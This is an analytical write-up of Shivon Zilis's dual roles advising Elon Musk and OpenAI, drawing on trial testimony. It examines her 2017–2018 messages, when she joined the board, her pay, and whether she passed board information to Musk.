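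Zilis also took notes, which Lopatto considered the most important evidence in the trial. Brockman kept notes of some meetings and a private journal, although Lopatto thought Zilis seemed to be the only person taking notes. Many of Zilis's messages went to Musk or his staff, so they show what she was telling his side at the time.

She seems to have reported the other founders' objections fairly. In one email she wrote that their "complete non-negotiable" was an ironclad agreement that neither Musk nor anyone else would have absolute control of the AGI they created. In another, she told Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, that the founders would not go ahead without that guarantee. "You and I can argue that's stupid all we want," she added, but they were "holding firm". Brockman and Sutskever made the same objection to Musk directly in September.

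She was less open with OpenAI. On 20 August 2017 she wrote that its $5 million for the third quarter was "albeit correctly, on hold", which suggests that she agreed with the freeze. She warned that finding out could have a big psychological effect on the founders. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever about the freeze on 1 September.

Musk also seems once to have suggested that Zilis, Birchall and another of his aides, Sam Teller, all join OpenAI's board so that he would control the nonprofit. Zilis wrote to Teller that she had not told the OpenAI team about this.

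If the board had four directors at the time, including Musk, three more seats would have given his side control, with four votes out of seven. If it had five, his side would have had four votes out of eight, enough to block a decision but not to win a vote, and the board would have exceeded the bylaws' limit of seven. The existing directors would also have had to elect all three candidates. The plan therefore had little chance, but it was the first known suggestion of a board seat for Zilis, and it came from Musk, who was counting on her vote.

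Zilis also helped Musk look for alternatives to OpenAI. In November 2017 Musk was considering creating an AI laboratory inside Tesla, and he offered Altman a seat on Tesla's board. Zilis emailed Musk a list of ideas, three of which involved developing AGI at Tesla. One was to turn OpenAI into a public benefit corporation owned by Tesla, and another was to recruit Altman as an "anchor" for Tesla's AI work. She also suggested trying to hire Demis Hassabis from DeepMind. This was odd work for an adviser to OpenAI, though Zilis was also advising Musk, for whom such work was ordinary.

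### "Close and friendly"

After Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should "stay close and friendly with OpenAI to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself. She wrote that the "trust game" was about to get tricky and that she would appreciate guidance on "how to do right by you".

Musk replied that Zilis should stay close and friendly with OpenAI, and that he planned to try to recruit several of its staff to Tesla. Zilis had proposed staying close, although the headline of The Verge's report, *Musk asked Shivon Zilis to stay ‘close and friendly’ with OpenAI* (2026), makes it sound like his idea. She then apparently updated him on OpenAI, including its plans for a profit-making company.

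Zilis told the jury that the founders were going through a "weird half-breakup" at the time, and that it was unclear where this left someone who worked with both sides. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy pointed out that Zilis had not remembered this context at her deposition. "Your long-lost memories have been recovered," Eddy said, and the judge upheld an objection to the remark. Lopatto thought this was one of several memories that had come back since the deposition and happened to help Musk's case.

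The text message is damaging even in context. Zilis's stated reason for staying friendly with OpenAI was to keep information flowing, and she asked how to do right by Musk rather than by OpenAI.

But Musk still had ties to OpenAI in 2018. OpenAI had announced that he would continue to advise it, and Altman sent him a draft of the capped-profit announcement in March 2019. OpenAI may have been happy for him to have some of the information Zilis passed on. However, while she was still advising OpenAI, she evidently also knew that Musk planned to recruit its staff.

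### When she joined the board

The date of Zilis's election determines whether she was an adviser or a director when OpenAI set up its profit-making company. The records conflict over whether she or Sue Yoon was on the board in 2019.

| Record | Lists Yoon? | Lists Zilis? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax return for 2018 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI LP announcement, dated 11 March 2019 (current copy) | No | Yes |
| OpenAI homepage, 11 March 2019 | Yes | No |
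| OpenAI website, November 2019 | Yes | No |
| Tax return for 2019 | Yes | No |
| Tax return for 2020 | No | Yes |

The two website entries come from Loeber, and the returns come from ProPublica's data. Zilis testified that she joined in 2020, which agrees with everything in the table except the announcement.

The announcement is weak evidence because OpenAI edited it after publication. A footnote in OpenAI's current copy dates the board list to 11 March 2019 and adds that it "does not reflect further board member updates", which would have been unnecessary on the day the post came out. The eight names also match the 2020 tax return exactly. Most likely, someone replaced Yoon's name with Zilis's after Zilis joined, and the footnote then gave the newer list the original date.

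By the autumn of 2021, a list on OpenAI's website had the same eight names plus Will Hurd, a former congressman who joined the board that May. This shows that OpenAI updated its public lists as the board changed. It does not prove that OpenAI changed the names in the announcement, because the list is worded differently and probably came from another page. If someone did change the announcement, Hurd's absence from it suggests that they did so before May 2021.

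Loeber wondered instead whether someone in marketing had made a mistake in the original post. That is also possible, since Zilis was already an adviser and someone could have confused the two roles. A copy of the post saved in 2019 would show which explanation is right. Loeber does not say whether he read a saved copy or the live page.

Under either explanation, Zilis was not a director in March 2019. If the announcement were right, OpenAI would have left her off its homepage, kept her off its website until at least November, omitted her from that year's tax return and left the wrong year uncorrected at the trial. If she had served alongside Yoon, the board would also have had nine directors, and no list from the period has nine names.

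Zilis therefore joined in 2020, though the month is unknown. If Yoon left in November 2019, the board had seven directors until Zilis joined. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, Zilis was an adviser and did not yet have a director's duties to the charity.

### Altman's invitation

Zilis testified that Altman invited her to join the board. She said she accepted because few people were interested in pursuing AGI for the benefit of humanity, and she wanted to be part of that.

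The directors still had to elect her. With all seven present, that took four votes, so Altman, Brockman and Sutskever needed at least one outside director to agree. Reports of her testimony don't describe the vote.

They don't give Altman's reasons either, but some are easy to guess. Zilis knew the AI industry and had followed OpenAI almost from the start. She was also on good terms with Musk, who kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020, and she had spent years helping the founders deal with him.

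Zilis was the only outside director paid in 2020. OpenAI's return lists her as working ten hours a week, the same number she had once offered for free, and her $200,000 in pay comes to about $385 an hour over a full year. The nonprofit paid nobody else as much that year, although some employees received more in total because OpenAI LP also paid them.

Her later pay looks like an ordinary director's fee. She received $100,000 in 2021, while Hurd received $67,433 for about eight months, which is nearly the same annual rate. They each received $75,000 in 2022. Her $200,000 for 2020 was much higher and may have covered advisory work as well as board duties. It is unlikely to include back pay for 2019, given the evidence about when she joined, although it equals two years' pay at the 2021 rate.

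### What the other directors knew

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever knew that Zilis had worked for Musk, because they had negotiated with him through her. It is less clear what the four outside directors knew, but her jobs at his companies were not secret.

The other directors knew less about Zilis's personal relationship with Musk. Brockman testified that he did not know about it until later, though he had been her friend for years. There is no sign that Altman knew about it in 2020. The other directors probably didn't know about the "close and friendly" text either, because it was private until the lawsuit made it public.

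Towards the end of 2020, Musk offered to father children with Zilis, and she had twins in 2021. She told Altman who the father was only in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. The board let her stay, and she resigned in March 2023 as Musk was starting a rival company, xAI.

The directors knew enough in 2020 that they should have been worried. Zilis had worked for Musk on AI at Tesla, so electing her risked bringing back part of the conflict that OpenAI had given as the reason for his departure. The problem would have been smaller if she had left Tesla by then, but reports of her testimony don't include dates for her individual jobs.

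OpenAI's rule on financial stakes did not cover this kind of tie. The annual disclosures were better suited to revealing it, but they relied on directors to volunteer the information, and Zilis had signed a confidentiality agreement about the children's father.

### Whose interests she served

According to OPB, OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that Zilis kept Musk informed of OpenAI's decisions after he left. One of them, William Savitt, said her relationship with Musk put her in a position to pass him information, "which she did". Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was on the board. Asked about divided loyalties, she said she had "an allegiance to the best outcome" of AI for humanity.

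Both sides had legal reasons for their positions. Fortune (2026) reported before Zilis testified that Musk's lawyers wanted her to support his account of the founders' promises to remain a nonprofit. Evidence that she had kept Musk informed would help OpenAI by suggesting that he had known about its plans for years and sued too late. Zilis was not a neutral witness either, since she had joined Musk's lawsuit in November 2024, though she withdrew before the trial.

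The documents support OpenAI's interpretation for 2017 and 2018. Zilis kept Musk's plans from the other founders, told him about theirs and asked Musk how to do right by him.

There is much less evidence from her time as a director. The CNN profile describes her as a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until 2023, but the messages it quotes are from 2018 and from the time of her resignation. None of the messages reported from the trial shows her giving Musk information from the board.

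Lopatto nevertheless doesn't believe that Zilis kept OpenAI's business from Musk, particularly the Microsoft deals Zilis approved. Lopatto bases this partly on Zilis's behavior in 2017, which is a good reason for suspicion. She also cites the children and the time Musk spent with them every week, but that doesn't help in judging Zilis's conduct in 2020, before any of them were born.

In 2023 Zilis voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment, the point at which Musk says the other founders "stole the charity". Her vote is good evidence that she made up her own mind about the deal, but it does not show whether she told Musk about it. Under questioning from Eddy, she also conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to avoid creating a profit-making subsidiary, which hurt Musk's case.
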